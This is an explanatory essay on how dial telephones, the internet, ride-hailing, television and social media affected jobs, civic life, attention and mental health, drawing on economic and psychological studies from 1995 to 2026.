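High turnover protected more operators than transfers did. Suppose an exchange has 100 operators, 40 per cent leave each year, and the company stops hiring permanent staff three years before the cutover. After one year 60 are left, after two years 36, and after three years about 22. If the dial removes 80 per cent of the jobs, 20 remain, so the company can keep almost everyone who is still there. It still needs a full switchboard until the cutover, so it has to fill the gaps with temporary operators, as the Bell companies did in the months before a cutover.

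This arrangement moved much of the loss from permanent staff to temporary staff, and to girls who would have applied for the job a year or two later. It did not protect everyone, since the census shows that older operators lost their places. The annual turnover of 40 per cent is also an average across girls who left within months and women who had stayed for fifteen years, so an exchange full of long-serving operators could not have reduced its staff as easily by waiting for them to leave.

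Experienced women kept some of the remaining work. Callers still needed operators for long-distance calls, directory enquiries and emergencies, which were harder to handle than local calls. In 1910 about 72 per cent of operators in the telephone industry were white American-born women aged 16 to 25. By 1940 only 28 per cent were, and 40 per cent of operators were married. A cutover to dial typically halved the number of operators in a town. The telephone industry's total workforce there fell by less, about 30 per cent, because the companies took on more clerks and mechanics.

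The number of operators nationwide kept growing for years because Americans made so many more calls. ETHW's *Telephone Operators* puts AT&T's peak at more than 350,000 operators in the late 1940s, when most Bell telephones already had a dial. The number then fell as callers began to dial their own long-distance calls too.

### The women AT&T would not hire

AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, and the Bell companies turned away every Black applicant even as the industry worried that it would run out of suitable young women. Feigenbaum and Gross note that the company partly caused the shortage, although they think the cost of manual service would eventually have led it to switch to dial anyway.

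Black women therefore lost no switchboard jobs when the dial arrived, but they gained little from the recovery that followed because most offices that hired typists and secretaries wanted white women. Would-be operators who went into restaurant work might also have taken jobs that Black women would otherwise have had. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this, since young white women's share of the replacement jobs did not rise. But their check groups all other workers together, so it could miss a loss among Black women if another group gained.

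The figures for newcomers describe young white American-born women, who had more jobs open to them than anyone else likely to need work. The finding that employment held up after an exchange switched to dial may not apply to workers other employers would have turned away.

The Bell companies began hiring Black operators during the Second World War, under pressure from civil rights groups, but hired them in large numbers only in the late 1960s. By then, as the historian Venus Green describes in *Race on the Line* (2001), new equipment was removing much of the operators' work that remained after the dial, and many of these women entered a shrinking occupation.

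## The internet and jobs, 1995 to 2026

In 1995, the American writer Jeremy Rifkin predicted that computers and networks would almost eliminate the jobs of telephone operators, factory workers, secretaries, sales clerks, bank tellers, librarians, wholesalers and middle managers. The number of telephone operators was already falling. Elon University includes his list in its collection of early forecasts about the internet. Among other writers at the time, some expected the internet to remove every middleman and others expected it to change very little. These forecasts can now be checked against thirty years of job counts.

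### Rifkin's forecast

Rifkin made his case in *The End of Work* and in articles and interviews. He estimated that as many as 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States, or 73 per cent, were vulnerable to automation. Machines had always destroyed jobs but had also led to new ones. According to Elon University's summary of a 1995 New York Times interview, Rifkin thought the new jobs would not come this time. He proposed a thirty-hour week, which the Senate had voted for in 1933. According to the summary of *The End of Work* on his foundation's website, he also thought it a delusion to retrain people for jobs that would not exist.

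New jobs did come, and the predicted mass unemployment did not. Construction and mining workers held 6.4 million jobs in May 2025, or 4.1 per cent of the national total, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). That puts the total at about 156 million, not counting the self-employed, which is some 32 million more than Rifkin's figure for 1995. Population growth explains part of the increase, so the share of people with a job is a better test. Among Americans aged 25 to 54, that share was about four in five in both 1995 and 2025.

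Rifkin did better on particular occupations. Telephone operators have nearly disappeared. Factories employed about 17 million Americans in 1995 and fewer than 13 million in 2025, and there are fewer secretaries and bank tellers. But several hundred thousand people still work as tellers, and there are more managers than in 1995. Most of the occupations on his list shrank, as he predicted, but they did not vanish. Like the American Federation of Labor in the 1920s, he could see which jobs were going but doubted that anything would replace them. He later repeated the argument, predicting that productivity would rise while employment fell, according to strategy+business' *The End of Work Revisited*.

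### Middlemen, and Clifford Stoll's doubts

Business writers of the 1990s called the removal of middlemen "disintermediation". A travel agent could see airline fares that customers could not, and a car dealer knew what the factory charged. Both earned some of their income from knowing more than their customers. If the web showed everyone the same information, customers could deal directly with the airline or the factory.

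The argument that the internet would eliminate middlemen was weak because a customer with access to ten thousand sellers needs help comparing them and some assurance that a stranger will send the goods. Amazon and eBay, which both opened in 1995, provided this help and charged sellers for it. Bill Gates was closer to right in *The Road Ahead* (1995), where he expected the network itself to become a universal middleman. Companies with websites replaced many of the people who had worked between buyers and sellers.

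Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had used computer networks for two decades, thought the internet was oversold. In Newsweek on 27 February 1995 (date from Poynter, 2015), he scoffed at the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers online. Amazon sold its first book that July. Stoll also wrote that "no online database will replace your daily newspaper" (reprinted in Wondermark's *True Stuff*).

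Stoll judged the network by the equipment of the day. He called reading a book on disc an unpleasant chore (The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*), which was true at the time. WJC (2018) points out in *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* that the companion book, *Silicon Snake Oil*, contains little about the World Wide Web. William Preece of the British Post Office had also made the mistake of judging the telephone by the equipment of the day in 1878.

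Some of Stoll's doubts held up. According to Elon University, he doubted in 1995 that home workers would replace offices. In 2019 fewer than 6 per cent of American workers mainly worked at home. The pandemic raised that share more than the web had, and it was about 13 per cent in 2024. Shops still take about five-sixths of American retail spending. But Stoll was wrong in general that the internet would change little, as he later admitted.

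### Travel agents

In 1995 travel agents used terminals connected to the airlines' reservation systems, and airlines typically paid agencies 10 per cent of the fare. US airlines began capping these commissions that year, and by 2002 the largest had stopped paying standard commissions. Agencies started charging customers instead. Chief Marketer's *Travel Agents & Agencies* puts the average fee at $10.37 a ticket, about a quarter of the $40 an agency once earned on a $400 fare.

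The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts these jobs by industry and by occupation. The table shows its industry counts, in thousands, for travel agencies and newspapers. These counts include the self-employed and all staff, such as managers, printers and bookkeepers.

| Year | Travel agency jobs | Newspaper jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 162.5 | 490.6 |
| 1997 | 191.6 | 454.1 |
| 2000 | 185.2 | 459.0 |
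| 2007 | 120.9 | 363.7 |
| 2010 | 92.6 | 266.6 |
| 2019 | 107.0 | 145.0 |
| 2021 | 68.9 | 113.1 |
| 2025 | 93.8 | 82.2 |

Travel agencies lost 99,000 jobs between 1997 and 2010, about 70 per cent of them in 2001, 2002, 2009 and 2010. In 2001 and 2002, a recession and the attacks of 11 September reduced travel while airlines were ending the commissions they paid agencies. Agencies lost 28,500 jobs in 2009 and 2010, after the financial crisis. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that employment fell slowly between those slumps and rose from 2010 to 2019, even as booking on a phone became easier. Agencies lost more than a third of their jobs in the pandemic, but most of those jobs came back.

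The occupation shrank more. Employers reported 124,030 travel agents in *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) and 90,500 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Travel Agents* gives 61,500 for 2025, including the self-employed, who made up 12 per cent. Without them, the total is about 54,000, which is 56 per cent lower than in 2000.

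Official forecasters had trouble predicting when travel agent jobs would decline. The bureau counted 82,800 travel agents in 2010 and expected 10 per cent more by 2020 (*Travel Agents*). By 2014 there were 74,100, and it expected online booking to cut the number by 12 per cent over the next decade (Travel Weekly, *Labor Department forecasts 12 percent drop in travel agent jobs by 2024*). The bureau now expects no change up to 2035, though it says artificial intelligence may limit demand.

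The remaining travel agents mostly sell trips that are awkward to book alone, such as cruises, group tours and business travel. Their median pay rose from $25,150 in 2000 to $50,160 in 2025, or by about 7 per cent after inflation. As feared, more than half of the occupation's jobs disappeared. Nobody has tracked the people who left, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for telephone operators, so we do not know how many found work that paid as well.

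### Newspaper staff

Newspapers lost jobs in good years as well as bad. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they employed 459,000 people in 2000 and 82,200 in 2025, a fall of 82 per cent. The number fell by about 3 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007, by nearly 10 per cent a year from 2007 to 2010, and by more than 6 per cent a year in the long recovery that followed. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* reports a separate monthly count of 78,800 for December 2025. Early in 2026 the Washington Post laid off more than 300 journalists, and the owners of the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette announced that it would close.

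Jobs in internet publishing and broadcasting grew from about 30,000 in June 1990 to nearly 198,000 in March 2016, while newspapers lost about 275,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The online jobs rose to about 112,000 in 2000, then fell to 65,400 by the end of 2003, after the dot-com crash. Nieman Lab's *There are now more Americans working for online-only outlets than newspapers* (2016) points out that many of the online jobs have little in common with newspaper work. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis's FRED Blog, the figures also don't suggest that large numbers of people moved from newspapers to online companies.

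The online jobs were also often in different places from the newspaper jobs that were lost. Rebuild Local News' *Research on Local News* reports that 3,500 newspapers have closed since 2005 and that no online start-up has appeared in 90 per cent of the communities left without a newspaper. Rebuild Local News campaigns for public support for local papers, so it has a reason to stress the losses, but the job counts also show losses.

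### What Craigslist did to local papers

Classified advertisements for jobs, flats and used cars brought in nearly $20 billion in 2000, or 40 per cent of American newspapers' advertising income. Craigslist, a website that Craig Newmark started in San Francisco in 1995, let people post most such advertisements free. It expanded to other cities in 2000, and served 115 places by 2005 and 331 by 2008.

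In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2021) used the staggered spread of Craigslist to separate the loss of classifieds from the internet's other effects. Craigslist carried no news, so it took advertisers from papers without giving readers another source of news. They scanned the staff lists of more than 1,500 daily papers from printed editions of a trade yearbook for 1995 to 2010. They used difference-in-differences, comparing papers in counties that had just got a Craigslist site with papers in counties that had not. They adjusted for population and the number of local internet providers because Craigslist reached large and well-connected places first.

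After Craigslist arrived, the average paper cut 1.2 of the roughly 21 managers, editors and other staff listed in the yearbook (about 6 per cent). Papers that had employed a manager for classified advertising, a sign that they relied on it, cut 14 per cent. Those papers also lost more of their politics editors, while their numbers of sports and entertainment editors did not change measurably. Papers kept the same number of pages, so each remaining editor probably had more to do. Craigslist did not reduce the number of newspapers.

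Political coverage then fell. In the 2021 version of a study by Djourelova, Durante and Martin, mentions of local members of Congress and candidates dropped by about 30 per cent, while mentions of national party leaders did not drop. The effect is smaller in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* (Djourelova, Durante and Martin, 2025). Butts (2025), in *The Surprising Link Between Craigslist, Classified Ads, and Political Polarization*, gives it as 12 per cent for candidates in local congressional races. This figure is safer because it comes from the finished study.

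Fewer people read a local paper after Craigslist arrived, especially those who had read it for the news, and they did not read more news online instead. Election turnout did not change, but voters became less likely to split their vote between the parties, and extreme candidates did better. Djourelova and colleagues think that voters who know little about their local candidates vote for the party, and can't tell a moderate from an extremist in a primary. Nobody in 1995 seems to have predicted that free online classified ads would affect who was elected to Congress.

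Craigslist's founder, Craig Newmark, said in 2013 that he was still waiting for hard evidence that the site had caused newspapers' losses. The Week's *Craigslist took nearly $1 billion a year away from dying newspapers* describes an earlier study, which found that papers relying on classifieds cut their advertising rates by 20.7 per cent and lost 4.4 per cent of their circulation after Craigslist arrived. The two studies make it hard to deny that Craigslist had an effect. But newspaper jobs fell by 42 per cent between 2000 and 2010, and a 6 per cent cut in the staff listed in a yearbook can't account for most of that. Google and Facebook also took the larger advertisements that Craigslist never carried.

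Ewing (2025), in *Changes in the News Industry and its Impact on Local News Production*, found that papers bought by investment firms cut their coverage of local politics and ran more sport and national politics. Towns whose papers lost more staff also had less competitive elections for mayor, according to *Newspaper Decline and the Effect on Local Government Coverage* (2019). The staff losses may not have caused this, since a town in decline might lose both its advertisers and its candidates.

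Some states have tried to slow the losses. Illinois gave local papers more than $4 million in tax credits in one year for employing over 250 journalists, or roughly $16,000 per journalist. Some of those journalists would have had jobs anyway, so the credits probably saved fewer jobs than that.

### Broadband and skilled workers

Anders Akerman, Ingvil Gaarder and Magne Mogstad looked beyond particular occupations in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (2015). The Norwegian government set out to bring broadband to the whole country, but limited funding meant some municipalities got it years before others. The three economists compared these municipalities as broadband spread in the 2000s, using official records that link workers to their employers.

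When the share of households in a municipality that could get broadband rose by 10 percentage points, the hourly pay of workers with degrees rose by about 0.2 per cent. At that rate, going from no coverage to full coverage would raise their pay by about 2 per cent. Workers without degrees did not gain, and by some measures they did slightly worse. Firms that took up broadband also got more output from each extra graduate and less from each extra worker without a degree. This is probably because broadband helps people who analyse, plan and persuade, and does some of the routine work of people who file, copy and pass on information. Akerman and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation only suggestive. According to Gray, electric motors had increased the value of planning and clerical skills in a similar way.

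In *The Internet and Local Wages* (2012), Chris Forman, Avi Goldfarb and Shane Greenstein linked the advanced uses of the internet that American businesses took up between 1995 and 2000 to faster wage growth in only 163 counties, about 6 per cent of the total. These counties were already large, rich and well educated. The researchers found almost no such link elsewhere. Admirers of the internet had expected it to spread prosperity to remote places, but in those years it did not.

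Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen found a much larger effect in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019). Undersea cables reached the African coast one country after another, mostly around 2010, and existing land cables then carried fast service inland. Using surveys from 12 countries, Hjort and Poulsen compared people who lived very close to a land cable with people slightly further away, before and after the undersea cable landed. The employment rate rose by 3 to 13 per cent, depending on the survey. Most of the new jobs were in skilled occupations, but people with little schooling gained too.

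David Roodman reanalysed the data in 2024 and found that most of these results did not hold up when he placed the survey locations differently. Hjort and Poulsen had counted only people within about 500 metres of a cable as connected, but most of the surveys could not measure location that precisely, and broadband also works beyond that distance. The African evidence therefore does not support a confident estimate. The study still contains no evidence that fast internet reduced employment.

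### How quickly occupations changed

In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers tested whether the internet years were unusually disruptive by measuring how the mix of American occupations had changed since 1880. They added up the size of the change in each occupation's share of all jobs, whether it rose or fell. If farmers fell from 10 to 6 per cent of workers and clerks rose from 5 to 9, those two changes would add 8 points to the total.

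By this measure, the years from 1990 to 2017 were the least disruptive since 1880. In earlier periods millions of people left farms and domestic service, and nothing after 1990 moved workers on that scale. The measure misses changes within an occupation, such as when a secretary stops typing letters and starts organising travel, and it does not distinguish retirements from dismissals. Still, it is strong evidence against the common belief that computers and the internet made jobs change faster than ever before.

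Deming and colleagues found signs that the pace of change has picked up. Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent of employment between 2013 and 2023, probably because of online shopping. Sales clerks were on Rifkin's list, but their share of jobs began to fall about twenty years after he wrote. Shops first needed good websites, warehouses and delivery networks, as factories had needed new buildings before they gained much from electric motors.

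### Trade, recessions and other software

Factory workers lost more jobs than any other group on Rifkin's list, and the internet was not the main reason. American factories cut nearly 6 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, when imports from China were rising fast. In *Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared places exposed to Chinese imports with places where many workers did routine work that computers could take over. Employment fell in the places exposed to imports. In the places with more routine work, better-paid and worse-paid jobs replaced clerical and production jobs, but total employment did not fall. The internet probably made it easier to run a supply chain across the Pacific, so trade and technology are not fully separate causes.

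Imports cannot explain the job losses among travel agents and local reporters, because their services are not imported. Recessions explain the timing of the losses better than their size. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu have shown that nearly all the job losses in routine occupations in the United States since the 1980s occurred in and around recessions, and that the jobs did not return in the recoveries. This fits Ewan Clague's point that employers often put off dismissals until a slump. If a recession alone had caused the losses at travel agencies, the jobs should have returned when people began travelling again, but after 2002 they did not.

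Software unrelated to the internet had also been eliminating jobs for years. Word processors reduced the need for typists in the 1980s, and page-layout programs replaced the people who assembled newspaper pages by hand. Newspapers lost 31,600 jobs between 1990 and 2000, before Craigslist had spread beyond the San Francisco area. The Norwegian and Craigslist studies largely separate the internet's effects from these other causes. Norwegian firms had computers whether or not broadband had arrived, and the papers that Craigslist had not yet reached went through the same recessions and bought the same software as the papers it had reached.

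### The car dealers' laws

State laws protected car dealers, who seemed obvious middlemen for the web to remove. From the 1930s onwards, most states passed laws to stop manufacturers from mistreating independent dealers, for instance by forcing unwanted stock on them. Many later barred manufacturers from selling to the public. In 1999 Ford was advertising used cars to Texans on a website at fixed prices and delivering them through dealers. Texas officials charged it with acting as a dealer without a licence, and a federal appeals court sided with the state in 2001.

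The dealers later used the same laws against Tesla, which sells its electric cars directly to buyers. New Jersey stopped its sales in 2014, then passed a law the next year that allowed it four shops. Texas, where Tesla moved its headquarters in 2021, still bars it from selling cars in its own showrooms, so Texans order them online.

Dealers argue that they compete with each other on price and honour warranties. Their critics reply that customers could still choose a dealer if these services were worth paying for. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2000 that selling direct could save 8.6 per cent of the price of a car, or $2,225 on a $26,000 one. The forecast was made at the height of the dot-com boom and assumed that factories would build each car to order.

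Car buyers gained something from the internet even though they still bought from dealers. Fiona Scott Morton, Florian Zettelmeyer and Jorge Silva-Risso found in 2001 that people who used Autobytel, a website that passed their requests to dealers, paid about 2 per cent less, or $450 on an average car. Dealers therefore lost part of the advantage of knowing more than their customers.

American new-car dealerships employed a little over a million people in 2000 and a similar number in the early 2020s. Laws restricting direct sales by manufacturers probably helped, because manufacturers tried to bypass dealers and were stopped by courts and regulators. But many American dealers would probably have survived without these laws, since manufacturers in much of Europe were free to sell directly and still sold most of their cars through dealers. It is hard to measure how much the laws protected dealers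 or how much they cost car buyers.

### Taxi drivers and ride-hailing

Many cities limited the number of taxis, which kept drivers' earnings up but left passengers waiting for cabs when it rained. New York had about 13,500 yellow cabs, each with a transferable licence called a medallion. Uber launched in San Francisco in 2010, and from 2012 it let ordinary drivers carry passengers in their own cars. An app sent each passenger a nearby driver, so drivers spent less time looking for customers. Judd Cramer and Alan Krueger found in 2016 that drivers for UberX, the company's cheaper service, spent a share of their working time with a passenger in the car that was about 30 per cent higher than taxi drivers' share.

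Taxi drivers protested against Uber in much of the world. They blocked roads in London, Paris, Berlin and Madrid on the same day in June 2014, and a year later some French drivers burned tyres and overturned cars. France and Germany forbade Uber to use drivers without a professional licence. Uber stopped using such drivers in France in July 2015 but kept its app for licensed ones, so the French protests changed who could drive for Uber, but taxi drivers still had to compete with it.

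*Drivers of Disruption?* (2018), by Thor Berger, Chinchih Chen and Carl Benedikt Frey, compares drivers' earnings and numbers in American cities that had Uber with those in cities that did not yet have it. After Uber arrived, taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 per cent relative to those elsewhere, as drivers had feared. The number of taxi drivers did not fall, although some people had feared that the app would destroy the occupation. The number of self-employed drivers grew sharply, since anyone with a suitable car could now join. The study covers the years up to 2015, when ride-hailing was still growing quickly, so it probably misses some of the later losses.

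New York drivers who had bought a medallion lost far more than 10 per cent. A medallion's price passed $1 million in 2014 and fell below $200,000 within a few years, as yellow-cab trips dropped from about 165 million in 2014 to 84 million in 2019. Many owners were immigrants who had borrowed nearly the whole price, encouraged by lenders while prices were climbing. The app caused the fall in trips, but reckless lending made that fall ruinous for owners. Several drivers took their own lives in 2018.

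That August the city stopped issuing most new licences for ride-hailing cars, and it soon set minimum pay for their drivers. This limited further competition, but the number of cars had already grown several times over. Medallion owners kept campaigning, and some went on hunger strike outside City Hall in the autumn of 2021. In November the city agreed to guarantee their loans if the main lender cut each balance to $170,000. An owner who had borrowed $600,000 was still paying for a licence that had lost most of its value.

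## The internet, social life and culture, 1995 to 2026

Critics of the internet in 1995 worried about friendships as well as jobs. Clifford Stoll, who doubted that people would shop online, also complained that the online world lacked human contact. The complaint predated the internet. In 1906 the British magazine Punch printed a cartoon of a man and a woman sitting together in a park, each absorbed in a wireless telegraph. According to the caption, which Diseases of Modern Life reproduces, they were not communicating with each other, as she was receiving a love message and he was getting the racing results.

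Four predictions about the internet are definite enough to check. Critics expected people to spend more time alone or with strangers online, and less with friends and family. They expected clubs, charities and political parties to lose members. They thought constantly skipping between pages would ruin people's concentration. After smartphones spread, around 2012, many said that social media were making young people depressed and anxious.

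### Television and civic life

Television reached most American homes some forty years before the internet did, so researchers have had longer to test people's fears about it. In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the political scientist Robert Putnam documented a fall in Americans' civic activity and trust that began in the 1960s. He attributed perhaps a quarter of the fall to television and other electronic entertainment, and about half to the passing of an unusually civic-minded generation. Each extra hour of television a day was associated with about 10 per cent less civic activity.

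People who dislike meetings may stay in and watch television, so the correlation proves little by itself. Two economists found better tests. Matthew Gentzkow (2006) compared American places that got television early with places that got it late, and estimated that television explained between a quarter and a half of the fall in election turnout since the 1950s. Benjamin Olken (2009) studied Indonesian villages, where mountains blocked the signal in some places. Villagers with better reception took part in fewer social activities and trusted other people less, though their village governments ran no worse. Putnam was probably right that television weakened civic life, but neither study tests his figure of a quarter.

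Parents and doctors also feared for children's minds, and in the 1970s some people blamed television for falling scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test. The American government had issued no licences for new stations from September 1948 to April 1952, because existing ones were interfering with each other, so some cities got television years before others. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2007), in *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, used this difference to test whether television was to blame. They took the scores of more than 300,000 pupils who sat tests in 1965, and compared pupils who had been small children before television reached their area with pupils from the same area who had been small children afterwards.

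Each extra year of television before school age raised later scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil up by less than one place in a line of 100. The estimate was uncertain, but it ruled out losses greater than about 0.03 standard deviations a year. The gains were largest for children whose families did not speak English at home or whose mothers had not finished high school. For children of highly educated parents, the effect was smaller and may have been negative.

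Gentzkow and Shapiro explain the difference by what television replaced. Children who would otherwise have heard little English learned words from it, while those whose parents would have read aloud to them may have learned slightly less. Television also took time from sleep and play. In 1959, researchers compared two Canadian towns, only one of which had television, and found that first-grade children who had it slept 13 minutes less a day and played 33 minutes less. The test scores cover only 1950s programmes and children under school age, so they don't show how television affected older children.

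### The Internet Paradox

Robert Kraut, Sara Kiesler and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University ran the first well-known study of how the internet affected social life. In 1995 and 1996 they gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection, and used software to record how much each person went online. Their first report, *Internet paradox* (1998), covered 169 people in 73 households. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, keep up with fewer people, and feel lonelier and more depressed. Kraut and colleagues called this a paradox because people had used the internet mainly to communicate, which usually improves well-being.

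The effects were small. The New York Times reported that an extra hour online each week was associated with a rise of about 1 per cent on the depression scale and the loss of 2.7 people from a social circle that averaged 66. The coverage was more alarming, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, quotes a news release about the "Negative Potential of Heavy Internet Use on Emotional Well Being". The study had no comparison group of families without the internet. Kraut and colleagues had recruited families through school journalism programmes and community organisations, so most had busy social lives that the internet could disturb.

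*Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, by Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, describes a further survey in February 1998 that brought the sample to 208 people. The table compares what was associated with heavier internet use in the two periods.

| Outcome | First 12 to 18 months | Over two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Size of social circle | Smaller | No overall effect |
| Talking with family | Less | No overall effect |
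| Loneliness | Higher | Higher at first, then no effect |
| Symptoms of depression | Higher | Higher at first, then lower |
| Stress | Higher | Higher |

The harm may have faded because the internet had become more useful or because the families had learned to use it better, and their data can't separate the two effects. The number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998. A person who went online in 1995 found few relatives there and had to choose between time with them and time with strangers online, but by 1998 many of those relatives had email. Instant messaging and useful local information had also arrived.

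A second study suggests that the explanation lies in the network. Kiesler and colleagues followed 446 people in the Pittsburgh area who had recently bought a computer or a television. Many of them were new to the internet in 1998, yet the heavier users generally gained from the start. Their social circles grew, they saw more of friends and family in person, and they trusted people more, but they also felt more stress and knew less about Pittsburgh. As the group went online, the only home activity that declined overall was watching television.

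The second study was meant to be an experiment in which a random half of the computer buyers got free internet service. Within six months, however, 84 per cent of the other half had bought it themselves, which left the researchers with only a correlation between use and well-being, as in the first study. Outgoing people became less lonely as they used the internet more, while shy people became lonelier. Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2001) call this pattern "rich get richer" in *Internet Paradox Revisited*. For most of the Pittsburgh families the predicted isolation lasted a year or two, but shy people may have had a lasting reason to worry.

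### British broadband and volunteering

Britain is an easier place to test whether the internet weakened communities, because early broadband speeds there depended on a home's distance from the telephone exchange, and engineers had chosen the exchange sites in the 1930s. Early broadband ran over the old copper telephone wires, and its speed roughly halved over the first two kilometres. Distance from the exchange made no difference to voice calls, so people in the 1930s had no reason to consider it when choosing a house.

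*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues, 2021) combined a map of these exchanges with surveys that followed the same people from 1997 to 2017. After broadband became common, around 2005, people who lived nearer an exchange became less likely to belong to civic organisations. Living 1.8 kilometres closer reduced membership by 4.7 per cent, so if 20 people in 100 would have belonged, about 19 did. The reduction was 7.8 per cent for groups such as volunteering associations and 5.1 per cent for groups such as political parties. Geraci and colleagues estimate that this affected about 450,000 people.

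Before fast internet arrived, how far people lived from the exchange made no difference to changes in membership, which makes other explanations less likely. Britain's local newspapers shrank in the same years, but they did so for people both near the exchange and far from it. The estimate covers everyone who lived nearby, including people who never bought broadband, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

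Geraci and colleagues found that broadband had no significant effect on how people got on with friends or how often they went to cultural events. It does seem to have reduced the time people gave to helping strangers and serving on committees.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. Parts of East Germany got broadband late by accident, because the telephone company had laid glass fibre that later proved incompatible with it. Bauernschuster and colleagues (2014) compared these areas with others and found no significant loss of social activity from broadband. Geraci and colleagues point out that Germans were already more active in their communities and used the internet more for community affairs, while the British used it more for shopping and entertainment. These differences might explain the contrasting results. That is a reasonable guess from two countries, and it fits Gentzkow and Shapiro's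 finding that a new medium's effect depends on what people would have done without it.

Americans, especially young ones, now see less of their friends. The US Surgeon General reported in 2023 that people aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and about 40 in 2020. The 2020 figure comes from the pandemic, and time diaries can't show how much of the earlier decline the internet caused. Still, the decline means that the positive results from Pittsburgh in 1998 may not apply to people who grew up with smartphones.

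### Attention

In 2008 the journalist Nicholas Carr asked whether Google was making us stupid. He thought that skipping and scanning online would wear down people's capacity for concentration and contemplation. The best-known statistic in this argument is unfounded. Many articles report that the human attention span fell from 12 seconds in 2000 to 8 seconds, a second less than a goldfish's. They usually cite a 2015 report from Microsoft in Canada, which took the figure from a statistics website. The BBC tried to trace the figure in 2017 and could find no research behind it.

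Better measurements give a mixed picture. Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, found that people at their computers stayed on one screen for about two and a half minutes before switching in 2004, and for about 47 seconds in recent years. But people may switch more because their work now arrives in more windows, so her figures don't show that they have lost the ability to concentrate. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2024) pooled results from 1990 to 2021 on a standard test of concentration, in which people race to cross out certain letters among similar ones. Adults improved slightly over that period, while children worked faster and made more mistakes.

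Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 467 adults agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks but keep calls and texts. Their attention improved by about as much as it normally declines over ten years of ageing, although only about a quarter of them kept the block on for most of that time. If attention recovers that quickly, Carr was right that the internet distracts people but probably wrong that it does permanent damage. The participants had learned to read before smartphones existed, however, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who had a smartphone at ten.

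### Facebook reaches the colleges

Mark Zuckerberg and fellow students launched Facebook at Harvard in February 2004, then opened it to other colleges in turn until September 2006, when anyone could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) matched the dates on which Facebook reached 775 American colleges to seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health. Other economists have used the spread of telephone cutovers and Craigslist in much the same way.

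After Facebook arrived at a college, its students' mental health got worse relative to that of students at colleges that did not have it yet. The decline was 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual effect of losing a job. With a decline of that size, about 27 students in 100 would count as depressed, up from 25. The effect was strongest in students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics already put them at risk of poor mental health, and more of those students also reported a diagnosis of depression, or had therapy or took antidepressants for it.

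Braghieri and colleagues think Facebook harmed students by leading them to compare themselves unfavourably with others. Those who lived off campus, and so missed more of the parties, suffered more. Students also came to believe that their classmates drank more, which matches what people posted at the time, but their beliefs about classmates' use of other drugs did not change. Under strong assumptions, Facebook would explain about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. That estimate is much less reliable than the main result because it assumes that later versions of the site had the same effect as the early one, which had no news feed.

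### Paying people to leave

In 2018, economists paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to close their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*). These users became happier and less anxious, knew less about the news and held less polarised political views.

Two years later, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a far larger version with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and reported it in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). All participants agreed to leave one platform before the 2020 election. A randomly chosen 27 per cent got $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest got $25 to stay away for one week. Both groups therefore knew they were in a study about leaving social media, which reduced the risk that people would report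 feeling better just to please the researchers. Meta staff worked on the study, but the outside academics had the final say on the analysis and the text.

The table shows these results alongside those from the colleges and from *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025), which combined ten smaller randomised trials.

| Study | People | What changed | Effect, in standard deviations |
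|---|---|---|---|
| Braghieri and colleagues | Students at 775 colleges | Facebook arrived | Mental health 0.085 worse |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2018 experiment | 1,661 Facebook users | Left for four weeks | Well-being 0.09 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | 19,857 Facebook users | Left for six weeks, not one | Emotional state 0.060 better |
| Allcott and colleagues, 2020 experiment | 15,585 Instagram users | Left for six weeks, not one | Emotional state 0.041 better |
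| May and colleagues | 1,491 people in ten trials | Stopped or cut down | Depression 0.25 better |

All five point in the same direction. In the Washington Post, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025, *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*) describe their 2020 results as equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". That is about a fifth of the benefit of an average psychological treatment. The Instagram result could be due to chance once the researchers allow for the many other outcomes they tested. It seemed to come mainly from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

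Phone records from 2020 showed that people who left Instagram spent all the time this freed on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment therefore compared Instagram more with TikTok or YouTube than with going out, and leaving every platform might have helped more.

The ten small trials found an effect about four times as large. Their participants were mostly women, with an average age of 24, and many trials asked them to cut down on several platforms at once, which may explain part of the gap. But small trials tend to overestimate effects, even after May and colleagues' correction for unpublished results, and participants who give something up for a study usually know what answers the researchers hope for. The 2020 experiment deserves more weight because it had more than twenty times as many participants as all ten combined.

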